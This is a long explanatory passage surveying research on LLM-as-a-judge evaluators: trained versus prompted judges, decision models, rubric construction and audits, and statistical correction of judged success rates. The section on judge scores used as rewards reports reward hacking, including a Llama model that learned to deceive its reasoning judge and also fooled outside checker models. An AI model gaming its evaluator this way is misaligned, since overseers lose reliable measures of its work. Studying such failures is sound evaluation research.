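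GPT-4 wrote the instructions, answers and grades used to train Prometheus. The developers balanced these examples by score and by length. Otherwise, a model could reduce its training errors by guessing the most common score or by learning that long answers usually score well. Balancing doesn't remove GPT-4's own biases, and Gao and colleagues warn that a judge trained on GPT-4's grades may inherit that model's preference for its own style.

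### Imitation and reinforcement learning

The four judges in the table learned by imitation, or supervised fine-tuning. For each example, training raises the probability of every token in the teacher's text, given the tokens before it. An explanation may be a hundred words long and the score a single digit, so most of this training is on the wording of the explanation.

Reinforcement learning rewards the verdict instead. The judge writes its own reasoning and a score, and a program compares the score with the correct one. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used this reward for scores from 0 to 9:

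reward = (81 − (judge's score − correct score)²) / 81

(G-Eval's first author is also called Liu, but that is a different team.) If the correct score is 6, the judge gets a reward of 1 for giving a 6, 77/81 (about 0.95) for an 8, and 0.69 for a 1. A reply without a valid score gets −1. The judge writes eight replies to each example, and training makes a reply more likely if its reward is above the average of the eight. A reply with a reward of 0.95 therefore becomes less likely when the other seven got 1.

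This method needs only correct verdicts, whereas imitation also needs a teacher's explanations. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) lies between the two. It trains the judge on pairs of judgements, one with the right verdict and one with the wrong verdict, to make the right one more likely relative to the wrong one.

Developers often combine the methods. Liu and colleagues first trained Qwen3 models to imitate the reasoning and scores of gpt-oss-120b, a larger open model, and then used reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning helped mainly with format, cutting unusable replies from 5–10% to less than 1%. With both stages, the 8-billion-parameter judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b was 0.89 (Krippendorff's alpha, 738 test examples), compared with 0.86 for reinforcement learning alone.

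### The judges of 2023 on new tasks

Huang and colleagues ran the four older judges on one another's test sets and on multi-turn conversations from MT-Bench. All four had been trained on single-turn requests. The first, second and fourth columns show accuracy, and the third shows Pearson correlation.

| Judge | JudgeLM's test | PandaLM's test | Prometheus's test | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
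| JudgeLM-7B | **82.4%** | 68.2% | 0.40 | 48.7% |
| PandaLM-7B | 66.4% | **69.0%** | 0.42 | 55.2% |
| Auto-J-13B | 77.8% | 72.2% | 0.61 | 51.7% |
| Prometheus-13B | 54.2% | 45.3% | **0.86** | 53.2% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 84.2% | 75.8% | 0.74 | 66.9% |

Bold marks a judge's result on its own test. Only Prometheus clearly beat GPT-4 on its own test, and it did badly on the others. Its figures for the first two tests come from scoring each answer separately and comparing the scores. When it chose directly between two answers, its accuracy on JudgeLM's test was only 24.6%.

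Even the one clear win over GPT-4, by Prometheus, is doubtful because GPT-4 wrote the grades in that test. The correlation of 0.86 means that Prometheus reproduced those grades better than a later GPT-4 with a different prompt did, not that it was the better judge. On PandaLM's test, which has human labels, GPT-4 beat all four trained judges.

The trained judges had also become less responsive to instructions. HaluEval tests whether a judge can spot invented facts. On its question-answering items, Prometheus-7B was right 47.9% of the time with a prompt about factual accuracy and 48.9% with its usual general prompt, while GPT-4 scored 72.5%. A judge trained to use a rubric may therefore still make little use of it. When Huang and colleagues asked JudgeLM and PandaLM to explain before giving a verdict, both still answered in their old format. Adding worked examples to the prompt reduced JudgeLM's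 accuracy on PandaLM's test from 68.2% to 41.1%.

Huang and colleagues conclude that training turned these models into classifiers for one task. To test this, they trained DeBERTa, a much smaller model that picks a label and writes nothing, on the same data. It reached 81.3% on JudgeLM's test, almost as good as JudgeLM, so the ability to write added little there. On Auto-J's test, though, DeBERTa scored only 31.7%, compared with 47.6% for a language model with the same training.

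### Polished wrong answers

Quinn and colleagues claim, but did not test, that fine-tuned judges over-credit fluent failures. LLMBar, which pairs plain correct answers with more polished wrong ones, gives this claim some support. On its four sets of pairs, the trained judges from 2023 chose correctly between 17% and 47% of the time, and GPT-4 between 64% and 77%. Guessing would give 50%, so the trained judges tended to prefer the wrong answer.

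These results make the claim plausible for judges of that generation, but they don't measure false passes. For example, a judge that gives a polished wrong answer 2 out of 5 and a plainly written correct answer 1 out of 5 has ranked them wrongly, but it would still fail both. Few studies have tested how often trained judges pass fluent failures when they see one output at a time, and neither LLMBar nor HaluEval contains agent runs.

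Huang and colleagues suggest that training a model to write fluent text may teach it to prefer such text. DeBERTa, which doesn't generate text, did a little better on LLMBar, where it was right 27% to 55% of the time. But GPT-4 also learned by predicting text and did best, so this can't be the whole explanation.

### What later judges changed

Training can work well when the task resembles the training data. Themis, a 2024 judge with 8 billion parameters, was trained on 58 datasets of ratings for generated text, including human ratings. According to Gao and colleagues, its average correlation with human ratings on SummEval was 0.553, higher than G-Eval with GPT-4 in either version of G-Eval's published results. Themis was better on consistency (0.600 against 0.507) and worse on relevance (0.474 against 0.548). Most other trained judges did much worse on SummEval. Prometheus 2 averaged 0.336,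 and CompassJudger-1, with 32 billion parameters, averaged 0.411.

The gains from training look even larger when the test closely resembles the training data. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning raised Qwen3-14B's agreement with gpt-oss-120b from 0.42 to 0.88. This is a best case, because the training and test examples came from the same collection and gpt-oss-120b had graded both. The figures also measure agreement with another model rather than with people.

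Liu and colleagues then gave the judge a rubric that gpt-oss-120b had written for each request. The untrained Qwen3-14B improved from 0.42 to 0.61, but the trained version improved only from 0.88 to 0.90. Presumably the trained judge had already learned most of what the rubrics contained from the training examples. For someone without labelled examples, writing a rubric is the obvious first step.

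A trained judge can also go out of date as the models it grades improve. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, trained Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-8B and Mistral-24B to choose between a right and a wrong answer from the same model. The weaker models that supplied answers got 17% to 26% of the maths questions right, and the stronger, mostly newer models got 42% to 50% right. Every judge trained on the weaker models' answers was less accurate on the stronger models' answers.

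That drop could mean that stronger models make subtler mistakes. A better test keeps the stronger models' answers as the test set and changes only the training data. Training on the stronger models' answers helped every judge, with DPO adding up to 7.6 percentage points for Mistral-24B, while imitation alone added little. The retrained judges still graded the weaker models' answers about as well as the old judges did. Most judges also did worse on questions they hadn't been trained on, even when the answers came from the same models, so some of what they had learned was specific to particular questions.

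Reinforcement learning may reduce one of the problems that Huang and colleagues found. *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Enhanced Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes judges that were trained to give yes/no verdicts on single images and then had to choose between two. The judge trained by imitation struggled with the new format, although the tasks were familiar, while the one trained by reinforcement learning adapted well. This confirms the earlier finding for imitation, but suggests that the problem comes partly from the training method. The result is weaker evidence about new subjects or criteria, since only the format changed.

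### Decision models and prompted judges

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), the most detailed recent comparison of trained and prompted judges, tests two decision models. Decision models return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. When grading an essay's grammar, for example, such a model might give level 2 a probability of 0.3 and level 3 a probability of 0.6. The first model tested, Perplexity's Decider, is a fine-tuned version of the open model Qwen3.8-27B. The second, Jev, is made by the company TypeSafe, which hasn't disclosed the model's training data.

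They were compared with GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, three fast, lower-priced models from 2026, with default prompts. All the judges assessed the same 5,003 text-criterion pairs, drawn from seven public benchmarks and grouped into nine panels. Two panels have yes/no criteria, and seven mostly use scales with three to five levels. The table shows how often each judge gave exactly the human label. It leaves out 364 yes/no judgements from the panels that mostly use scales.

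| Panel | Judgements | Jev | Decider | Luna | Gemini | DeepSeek | One rater against the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry answers (yes/no) | 819 | 81.0% | 80.3% | 77.8% | 76.1% | 79.2% | – |
| HealthBench replies (yes/no) | 406 | 77.1% | 75.4% | 70.4% | 79.6% | 76.4% | – |
| Learners' essays | 1,548 | 13.4% | 47.1% | 14.1% | 29.8% | 15.0% | 51.4% |
| Single chatbot turns | 525 | 56.2% | 50.1% | 57.7% | 60.6% | 59.5% | 63.8% |
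| Whole chatbot dialogues | 225 | 48.6% | 41.1% | 46.7% | 56.9% | 46.9% | 64.9% |
| Assistant replies (HelpSteer2) | 360 | 48.6% | 63.1% | 39.2% | 54.6% | 46.8% | – |
| Long answers to questions | 360 | 68.7% | 69.5% | 71.6% | 67.4% | 65.0% | 55.4% |
| Replies in Topical-Chat | 216 | 62.0% | 60.6% | 62.5% | 65.6% | 58.8% | 61.7% |
| Replies in PersonaChat | 180 | 56.4% | 57.8% | 60.6% | 60.6% | 57.8% | 72.6% |

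Each decision model had 27 comparisons with a prompted judge, three per panel. Jev was significantly better in four and worse in four. The Decider was better in eight and worse in five. All five losses were on the two panels of chatbot conversations, and six of the eight wins were on the essays and HelpSteer2.

The HelpSteer2 wins are weak evidence of good judgement. The Decider's training data included that dataset's labels, and a rule that gives the same fixed scores regardless of the reply is right 60.0% of the time, not significantly less often than the Decider. The long answers have a similar problem. A rule based only on whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user wrote the answer reaches 68.1%, and no judge was significantly better. The Decider's success on essays remains unexplained.

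Jev completed all nine panels for $0.063 in 29 seconds. Judging one criterion at a time, Luna cost 29 times as much, DeepSeek 66 times and Gemini 325 times, and they took between 14 minutes and 1 hour 45 minutes. The cost ratios for the Decider were similar. The overall pattern was the same with more expensive models from the same three companies. The tradeoff for a decision model's speed is that it gives no explanation, so a user who disagrees with a verdict has only a probability to examine.

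Decision models also provide a new way to test the idea behind G-Eval's weighting. In one mode, the model's verdict is its most probable level, and in another it is the probability-weighted average, rounded to the nearest level. The average was significantly better for Jev on four of the seven panels with scales and never significantly worse. For the Decider, it was better on two panels and worse on two. The two modes also present the levels differently, so the weighting may not explain all the differences in results.

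### The whole rubric or one criterion at a time

A decision model reads all the criteria in one request. To make the comparison fairer, Rao and Callison-Burch ran the prompted judges first with one criterion per request and later with the whole rubric. A single impression can affect several of a judge's scores, so one might expect the judges to do worse with the whole rubric.

Reading the whole rubric made little difference to accuracy. Only four of the 27 comparisons between the two methods were significant. On the essays, reading the whole rubric raised Luna's accuracy by 5.9 points and Gemini's by 6.1, but it lowered Luna's by 5.3 points on the long answers and Gemini's by 4.5 on HelpSteer2. Only the two gains on essays remained significant after correcting for the number of tests. Without the essays, overall accuracy did not change significantly for any of the three judges.

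Individual verdicts changed more. Luna gave a different verdict on 24.3% of judgements when it read the whole rubric, compared with 13.8% when it repeated the same whole-rubric requests on a sample. The gap was smaller for Gemini (11.6% against 7.4%). Similar accuracy doesn't rule out a halo effect, because scores could become more alike without becoming less accurate on average.

Judging criteria separately took 4.9 times as many requests but cost only about 1.8 times as much with Luna and Gemini. Most of the expense comes from the text a judge writes about each criterion, which it has to write whether the criteria are judged separately or together.

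### Why the median of three judges did not help

Prompted judges shared most of the decision models' most confident errors in tests by Rao and Callison-Burch, even though a decision model returns probabilities directly and a prompted judge reasons in words first. They took the 12 wrong verdicts in which Jev was most confident on each of the seven panels with scales. The three prompted judges gave the same wrong answer in 242 of 252 cases (96.0%), compared with the 50.3% expected from how often they gave that answer to texts with the same criterion and label. For the Decider's most confident errors, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

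Some of these "errors" may be disputed labels, since the human raters had disagreed on 62 of the 72 Jev cases with several ratings. HealthBench provides cleaner evidence because physicians were unanimous on 11 of Jev's 12 most confident errors there. The prompted judges repeated Jev's answer in 32 of 36 verdicts, when about 10 would be expected.

On the six HealthBench criteria that the Decider most confidently and wrongly marked as met, the prompted judges agreed with it in 13 of 18 verdicts. On the six that it most confidently and wrongly marked as unmet, they agreed in only 3 of 18. A second judge may therefore be less likely to catch a false pass than a false fail, though twelve cases are too few to establish this.

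Combining judges worked less well than hoped because the judges shared errors. On HealthBench, Luna, Gemini and DeepSeek were right 70.4%, 79.6% and 76.4% of the time. If their mistakes had been independent, a majority vote would have been right about 85% of the time, but it was right 77.4% of the time, which is worse than Gemini alone.

For scores on a scale, the panel uses the median instead of a majority vote. If an essay deserves a 4 and the judges give it 3, 3 and 4, the median is 3, so two strict judges outvote the accurate one. This happened often on the essays, where the median was 12.8 points less accurate than Gemini. Human raters placed 36.3% of the essay scores at level 4 or 5, while Jev and the three prompted judges each placed at most 4.2% there. The median did not beat the best single judge on any panel, although Rao and Callison-Burch chose that judge after seeing the results,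 which gives it an advantage. Adding Jev as a fourth judge didn't help significantly.

The essays also show that judges do not always over-credit texts. On six of the seven panels with scales, Jev and the prompted judges all gave lower scores on average than people did, while the Decider did so on only four.

A cheaper combination keeps the decision model's confident verdicts and sends the rest to a prompted judge. With Jev as the decision model, this matched the best prompted judge for less than half the cost on seven of the nine panels. Huang and colleagues reported a similar saving in 2024 with a fine-tuned judge backed up by GPT-4. Adding a prompted judge to Jev barely improved accuracy, because some of Jev's confident verdicts are wrong, and the prompted judges would have repeated most of those errors. Even with the best possible confidence cut-off, no combination of Jev and the cheaper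 prompted judges beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 points.

### A bonus for less common languages

Trained and prompted judges also both give higher scores in languages with less training text. Eight open-weight evaluators with different designs and training showed this bias when they scored the same instructions and answers in 23 languages. The leading prompted judges of 2026 show it too.

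Tests that compare two answers don't detect this bias. Suppose a right answer scores 6 in English and a wrong one scores 4, and both score 1.5 points higher in Swahili. The right answer scores higher in both languages, but with a pass mark of 5, the wrong answer fails in English and passes in Swahili with 5.5. The evaluators chose the better answer more than 90% of the time, yet with a single pass mark their acceptance rates differed by up to 43% between languages.

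The scores tend to be higher when the model is less certain, although uncertainty doesn't explain the whole effect. The bias makes a safety filter that uses the same pass mark for every language more likely to let through harmful text in a less common language. A judge that chooses between answers in different languages may behave differently, as M-Prometheus did when it favoured English over Chinese.

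### When a judge's score becomes a reward

A developer can also use a judge to train another model. That model writes several answers, the judge scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. The 2023 G-Eval paper warned that a model trained this way might learn to satisfy the judge's criteria instead of people's.

Liu and colleagues tested the effect of a long training run. They used Qwen3 judges trained on gpt-oss-120b's scores to train three small models, including Llama-3.1-8B, on about 117,000 requests. The reward was the probability-weighted score, as in G-Eval. As an outside check on the judges, gpt-oss-120b periodically scored the models' answers to 1,000 new requests.

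Most models trained with judges that scored without reasoning first eventually earned close to the maximum of 9 from their judge, but their scores from gpt-oss-120b rose and then fell. This is reward hacking, in which a model earns more reward while getting worse at the task. Larger judges delayed it but didn't prevent it, and giving the 14-billion-parameter judge a rubric for each request didn't prevent it either. That judge agreed with gpt-oss-120b at 0.90 on a fixed test, so high agreement on ordinary answers doesn't guarantee reliable scores once training pushes a model toward answers that the judge overrates.

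Liu and colleagues read the answers of a Llama model trained with a judge that reasoned before grading, and found that the model had learned to deceive its judge instead of doing what users asked. Its answers also fooled gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1. Scores from gpt-oss-120b had kept rising for models trained this way, which made reasoning judges seem to solve the problem. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, this small 2024 model scored 89.6% on the creative-writing part of the Arena-Hard benchmark, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%.

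This result supports the warning in the G-Eval paper and extends it to unrelated models, since the judge was a Qwen model and the trained model was a Llama model. The outside check by gpt-oss-120b also failed, probably because the small judge had learned that model's blind spots along with its reasoning. Judges trained by reinforcement learning alone, without that reasoning, led to ordinary reward hacking, which gpt-oss-120b detected.

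One remedy is to tie the judge's score to a measured result. *Correct Is Not Enough* (Han, Shi et al., 2026) does this with TraceLift, a method for training a "planner" that writes the reasoning for a maths or programming problem. A second model, with fixed weights, uses the reasoning to produce an answer, which a program checks. A trained judge also scores the reasoning from 0 to 1. It learned from 6,000 problems, each with one good piece of reasoning and several with planted flaws. A language model had graded all of this reasoning against a rubric.

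TraceLift multiplies the judge's score by the reasoning's "uplift", which is the second model's success rate with the reasoning minus its success rate without it:

reward = 0.5 × result of the check + 0.5 × judge's score × uplift

Suppose the judge gives a plan 0.9, but the second model succeeds in one of three attempts with the plan and two of three without it. The uplift is −1/3, so the second term subtracts 0.15 from the reward. If that term used only the judge's score, it would add 0.45. A harmful plan loses more reward when it reads well.

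Han and colleagues compared several rewards on programming problems, with Qwen2.5-7B as both planner and second model.

| Reward | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| No training | 50.5% |
| Result of the check only | 52.3% |
| Result of the check and judge's score, no uplift | 51.6% |
| Judge's score × uplift only | 52.7% |
| Full TraceLift reward | 54.9% |

Adding the judge's score without the uplift was slightly worse than leaving the judge out, but the gap is only about 9 of 1,228 test items and could be chance. The full reward beat the check alone by about 32 items, and it also came out ahead with two other models and on maths problems. The planner's reasoning was shorter on average with the full reward than with the check alone (136 tokens against 166), so longer reasoning doesn't explain the lead.

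TraceLift requires tasks where a program can check the answer, such as programming and school maths. The open-ended requests that Liu and colleagues studied can't be checked this way, so the developer has to rely on people to notice when the scores no longer reflect the quality of the responses.

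## Improving a judge without retraining it

A developer can improve a judge without training it by rewriting its rubric or correcting its scores afterwards. Rewriting the rubric changes the verdicts on individual outputs, while correcting the scores adjusts only the overall success rate to account for the judge's known errors. Both methods need examples of good and bad outputs, which people usually have to label.

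### Building evaluators from human ratings

RubricForge searches for one better rubric. Ryan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AutoMetrics*, instead combine several small evaluators. They start with a description of the task and some outputs that people have rated, even if only with a thumbs up or down. The method has four steps:

1. A language model writes 17 evaluators for the task. Ten apply a single criterion, five apply a full rubric, and two use worked examples or an optimised prompt.
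2. A search picks the 30 most relevant evaluators from these 17 and a bank of 48 published metrics.
3. A regression weights each evaluator by how well its scores predict the human ratings. It keeps the five with the largest weights and recalculates. A final filter drops any generated evaluator with a negative weight.
4. The program writes a report of the weights and correlations for a person to check.

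In this regression, an evaluator's weight is proportional to its correlation with the ratings. If three evaluators of travel plans correlate with the ratings at 0.4, 0.3 and 0, their weights are 0.8, 0.6 and 0. This simple rule suits small samples, but it counts two evaluators in full even when they measure the same quality.

The table shows Kendall's tau with human ratings. The hand-written baseline gives the judge the instructions that the human raters had received.

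| Task | GPT-4o-mini, hand-written | GPT-4o-mini, AutoMetrics | Qwen3-32B, hand-written | Qwen3-32B, AutoMetrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified sentences | 0.272 | 0.321 | 0.294 | 0.316 |
| Chatbot helpfulness | 0.259 | 0.324 | 0.334 | 0.342 |
| Product descriptions | 0.161 | 0.334 | 0.272 | 0.382 |
| Code completions | 0.069 | 0.160 | 0.025 | 0.145 |
| Travel plans | 0.199 | −0.034 | 0.276 | 0.365 |

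AutoMetrics did better in nine of the ten comparisons, but several gains are within the margin of error. The exception was GPT-4o-mini on travel plans, where there were only 37 training examples. The datasets ranged from 72 travel plans to about 20,000 chatbot replies. The clearest gains were on code completions, where the best published metric reached 0.138 by itself. Results levelled off at about 80 ratings.

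These correlations can't show whether AutoMetrics reduces false passes. In a separate test, it scored deliberately worsened outputs lower than the originals in 81% to 98% of cases, depending on the dataset. But a worsened output can score lower than the original and still pass.

Ryan and colleagues also used AutoMetrics to guide a search for a better agent prompt on τ-bench's airline tasks. The agent's success rate on 25 test tasks rose from 60% to 72%, compared with 68% when the search used the environment reward directly. The margins of error overlap, so the two methods did about equally well. AutoMetrics still needed the environment reward, because it had learned its evaluators from 200 runs labelled by that reward.

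The evaluators also work less well with a different judge model. A developer who switches models therefore has to repeat the process.

### Auditing a rubric as a measuring instrument

According to *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026), a judge with a new rubric is in effect a new measuring instrument. A judge with a vague rubric that asks for helpful, factual and clear answers may, for example, give a high score to a fluent reply that promises 60 days to return electronics when the shop's policy allows 30.

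Roy and colleagues, who work at Amazon, build rubrics from 1,000 pairs of answers in which people preferred one to the other. For each pair, a model lists 5 to 15 criteria on which the answers differ. Further steps merge the duplicates and select the final criteria. On one dataset, this reduced 3,151 candidates to 20. The audit then asks four questions about any rubric, whatever its origin:

- Does each criterion describe one behaviour that a judge can observe?
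- Do different judges agree when they use it, and does each judge agree with itself?
- Does it help a judge predict which answer people prefer?
- How often do answers written to exploit its wording get a high score?

None of the six methods of producing rubrics was best on every question. Agreement between judges was also a poor guide to how often exploit answers succeeded. Two methods had similar agreement (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.58 and 0.56), but exploit answers succeeded 33% of the time with one and 52% with the other.

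PReMISE repairs a rubric in two ways. The first is to remove criteria that separate answers without favouring the one people prefer. Length is a typical example, since people may prefer the longer answer only half the time. Removing such criteria raised accuracy at predicting preferences from 65.0% to 68.6%, averaged over three judges and four datasets with 3,000 test pairs each. The second is to rewrite criteria, for instance by capping the score when an answer breaks a condition. PReMISE keeps a rewrite only if exploits succeed less often and agreement between judges stays about the same. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, exploits succeeded 46.4% of the time before the rewrites and 36.0% after.

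The second repair left preference accuracy almost unchanged, at 64.9%. Preference accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, so it could stay the same even if more good answers now miss a fixed pass mark. None of the audit's four questions measures whether they do. The exploit rates are also uncertain, because in a check people confirmed only 72.7% of the exploits that a model had flagged.

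The other five methods also generate their rubrics automatically, so the comparison doesn't show that PReMISE improves on a hand-written rubric. One of them, Auto-Rubric, matched PReMISE's repaired rubric on preference accuracy, at 68.7%. The smaller judge, Qwen3-32B, was less accurate with the repaired rubric than with no rubric.

### Credit and blame for single checks

*Rubrics Carry the Standard* (Asgari, Ying and colleagues, 2026) measures false passes and false fails separately. Its main test uses reports on 12 invented cloud-computing systems with known security weaknesses. A report passes only if the judge answers yes to every check in the rubric.

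To find out which checks are useful, they divide responsibility for each failed report equally among the checks that the judge answered no. If the report was flawed, each share counts as credit. If it was correct, each share counts as blame. They illustrate this with four checks and five outputs:

| Output | Truth | Checks answered no | Shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Flawed | A | A gets 1 credit |
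| 2 | Flawed | A, B | A and B get 1/2 credit each |
| 3 | Flawed | B, C, D | B, C and D get 1/3 credit each |
| 4 | Correct | D | D gets 1 blame |
| 5 | Correct | None | – |

Check A has 1.5 credits and is the only check that catches output 1, so deleting it would create a false pass. Check D has a third of a credit and one unit of blame. Deleting it would let the correct output 4 pass, and B and C would still catch output 3. After deleting D, the developer could delete either B or C, but not both, and so needs to recalculate the shares after every change.

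The equal split is an exact Shapley value, a standard way of dividing a joint result. If we add the checks to the rubric in random order, the first check answered no decides the verdict, and each check answered no is equally likely to come first. The calculation takes little work because it needs only the judge's stored answers and one pass/fail label per output. A check that gets no credit may still be useful, since the labelled outputs may not include the flaw it tests for.

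### How labelled reports changed the rubric

The table shows verdicts on 108 security reports in October 2026, with Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the judge.

| Rubric | Correct reports passed (of 36) | Flawed reports passed (of 72) |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 35 | 12 |
| Written by Claude Opus 5.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Written by Opus, then revised using 36 labelled reports | 30 | 0 |
| Hand-written, then revised by Opus four times without labels | 2 | 1 |

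Opus's first rubric caught nearly every flaw but also failed almost all the correct reports. It required extras the task had not asked for, such as advice on fixing the problems. Some labelled examples were correct reports without this advice, so Opus made it optional. Opus also added an open-ended check for any other real weakness the report had missed.

That check explains the improvement over the hand-written rubric. The hand-written rubric wrongly passed 12 reports, all of which omitted a weakness that the rubric's author had not anticipated. The revised rubric caught all 12, but it also failed five more correct reports.

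The 108 reports include the 36 labelled ones, so reports from the eight systems that supplied no labels are a fairer test. On these, the revised rubric passed 18 of the 24 correct reports and none of the 48 flawed ones, while the hand-written rubric passed 23 of the correct reports and 8 of the flawed ones. The labels therefore reduced false passes but increased false fails, and balanced accuracy was 87.5% for the revised rubric and 89.6% for the hand-written one.

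Results were better on RAGTruth, a collection of answers and summaries that people had checked for invented content. After Opus revised its own rubric using 48 labelled responses, the judge passed 40 of 56 faithful test responses, up from 24, and caught 50 of 56 unfaithful ones, down from 51. But a judge with no checklist did about as well on the full set of 160, passing 80.6% of faithful responses and catching 88.1% of unfaithful ones. A checklist matters more when a response may have left something out. Without one, Sonnet passed every security report that omitted a planted weakness.

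### Why a model shouldn't revise a rubric unsupervised

Asking a model to look for gaps and ambiguities in the hand-written rubric made the rubric much worse, as the last row of the table shows. Opus again added demands for advice. When it reviewed the rubric revised with labels, it deleted the open-ended check in nearly every system, calling it vague in one note. The share of unanticipated omissions that the judge caught then fell from 100% to 25% in one run and 8% in another.

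The reviewing models deleted 186 checks across all revisions of the security rubrics. Of these, 78 had each caught at least one flawed report that no other check caught, and only 2 had been assigned any blame.

Asgari and colleagues prevented most of this damage by deciding on each proposed change separately. Their rules protect any check that came from people or labelled examples, or that is the only one to catch a flaw, and reject new checks that fail a correct report. With these rules, 9 of 10 series of revisions stayed within five points of their starting quality on the eight test systems. The rules need labels for each rare kind of flaw, preferably at least two, and they preserve a good rubric but don't improve it.

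### Learning a rubric from expert writing

Published work by good writers can take the place of new human ratings. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) removed a section from each of a set of research papers and had models write a replacement. GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 preferred the replacement to the original 63.5% to 84.6% of the time. With rubrics that GPT-5.6 generated, the replacement always scored higher.

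The researchers, most of them at Meta, then improved the instructions for generating these rubrics. In each round, an optimiser model received the current instructions, the average score gap between human and model text, and the cases where the model's text had scored higher. It then rewrote the instructions to widen the gap in favour of the human text. This took seven rounds and only 52 examples from 13 papers.

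With Muse Spark 1.1 as the judge, the average score of the human sections in the validation papers rose from 3.4 under the early rubrics to 5.0 under the later ones, while that of the model's sections fell from 7.6 to 2.7. Stricter judging alone would not have raised the human scores. The early rubrics rewarded sections that summarized the whole paper, while the later ones rewarded including only what belonged in the section.

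This method assumes that the human text is better, and a rubric could widen the gap just by penalising a typical AI style. The human sections led GPT-5.6 by 1.39 points for well-written papers but 0.37 for poorly written ones, which suggests that the rubric measured more than AI style. Li and colleagues didn't set a pass mark, so their scores can't be converted into false-pass rates.

The judge mattered as much as the rubric. Even with the optimised rubrics, Qwen3.5-27B scored model text above human text by 0.55 points on stories and 0.39 on Wikipedia articles, while the three stronger judges scored the human text higher on both. The choice of optimiser also mattered. Kimi K2.6 and Claude Opus 5 produced rubrics that favoured the human sections, but Muse Spark 1.1 struggled to do so.

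By contrast, Asgari and colleagues found that changing the judge made little difference with their hand-written rubric. Their three judges passed between 97% and 100% of correct reports. But all three were Claude models, and they only had to compare a report with a list of facts. With a general scale and a pass mark of 5 out of 5, Claude Haiku 5.5 passed 12.5% of correct reports and Opus passed 79.2%.

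### Correcting the success rate

A judge with a good rubric still makes mistakes. A developer who knows its error rates can solve the earlier formula for the reported success rate to get the true one:

true rate = (observed rate − false-pass rate) ÷ (true-pass rate − false-pass rate)

In the earlier hypothetical case, a judge with a true-pass rate of 0.9 and a false-pass rate of 0.3 passed 42% of an agent's attempts. The formula gives (0.42 − 0.3) ÷ 0.6 = 0.2, which is the agent's true success rate.

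In practice, nobody knows the two error rates exactly. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee et al., ICML 2026) estimates them from a calibration set, a sample of outputs that both people and the judge have graded. It also calculates a confidence interval that reflects the limited size of both the calibration set and the test set.

These intervals can be wide. Suppose the hypothetical judge's calibration set has 100 successes and 100 failures, and the agent attempted 200 tasks. Their variance formula then gives a 95% interval of about 3% to 37% around the corrected 20%. Even with unlimited tasks, the margin would be about 12 points either way, because the judge's error rates would still be uncertain. A small pilot can help narrow the interval by showing whether to use the remaining labels on successes or failures.

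People could also grade a sample of the test outputs themselves instead of using a judge. Lee and colleagues compared the two approaches with the same number of human labels. On Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two chatbots' answers, none of the seven judges they tested gave a more precise estimate than the human labels alone, though GPT-4.1-mini did on AlpacaEval, another benchmark of chatbot answers. Their formula implies that a judge equally accurate on successes and failures must be right at least 85% of the time to help at all. Such a judge with 90% accuracy helps only when the true success rate is between about 17% and 83%.

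### A judge near chance and a good judge

The G-Eval-style judge that Quinn and colleagues tested on τ-bench had a true-pass rate of 0.200 and a false-pass rate of 0.173. The formula corrects its reported pass rate of 17.7% to the true 16.1%, but this is guaranteed because both rates come from the same 62 runs. The table shows what happens if the judge keeps these rates but passes a slightly different number of runs in a new batch of 62.

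| Runs passed | Corrected success rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | −44% |
| 11 | 16% |
| 12 | 76% |
| 13 | 136% |

One extra pass moves the estimate by 60 percentage points, and two of the four results are impossible. The formula divides by the difference between the two rates, which is only 0.027 here, so it multiplies any chance variation by 37. A judge that barely distinguishes successes from failures provides almost no information for a correction to use. With four labelled examples in the prompt, the same judge passed failures more often than successes, so the formula's estimate of the success rate would fall as the judge passed more runs.

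Sonnet with the hand-written security rubric is a much better judge. Its true-pass rate was 35/36 (0.972) and its false-pass rate was 12/72 (0.167), a difference of 0.806. If it passed 28 of 62 new reports (0.452), the corrected pass rate would be (0.452 − 0.167) ÷ 0.806, or about 35%. One extra pass would raise the estimate to 37%.

The interval would still be wide, from about 18% to 52%, mainly because 62 reports is a small sample. With thousands of reports, the margin would shrink to about 7 points, slightly better than the margin of about 9 points from having people label 108 randomly chosen reports without using the judge.

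The correction can't identify which verdicts are wrong. About 7 of the 28 passed reports would be flawed, and a developer who trained an agent on the passed reports would still be training it on the flawed ones.

The formula also assumes that the judge's error rates stay the same. Lee and colleagues show that the estimate remains unbiased when the share of correct outputs changes, but a change in the kinds of flaw can bias it. This judge caught every planted flaw and missed every unanticipated omission. If half of the flawed reports in a new batch had such omissions, its false-pass rate would be 50% instead of 17%. With a true success rate of 35%, the judge would pass about 67% of the reports, and the formula would lower this only to 62%.

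When a known feature such as length affects the judge, Lee and colleagues suggest estimating its error rates separately for each group of outputs and averaging the corrected results. This could also help with fluency, but every group needs its own labelled successes and failures.

### Comparing two systems

Using one calibration set for several systems saves labels, but a judge may make more mistakes with one system than with another. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example in which this reverses the result. On biology questions from the MMLU-Pro exam, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The table shows the lead that each method estimated for Gemma, with Mistral Large as the judge.

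| Method | Gemma's estimated lead (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Formula, with shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Formula, with separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to 52.8 |
| PPI++ | 14.9 | 5.9 to 23.7 |

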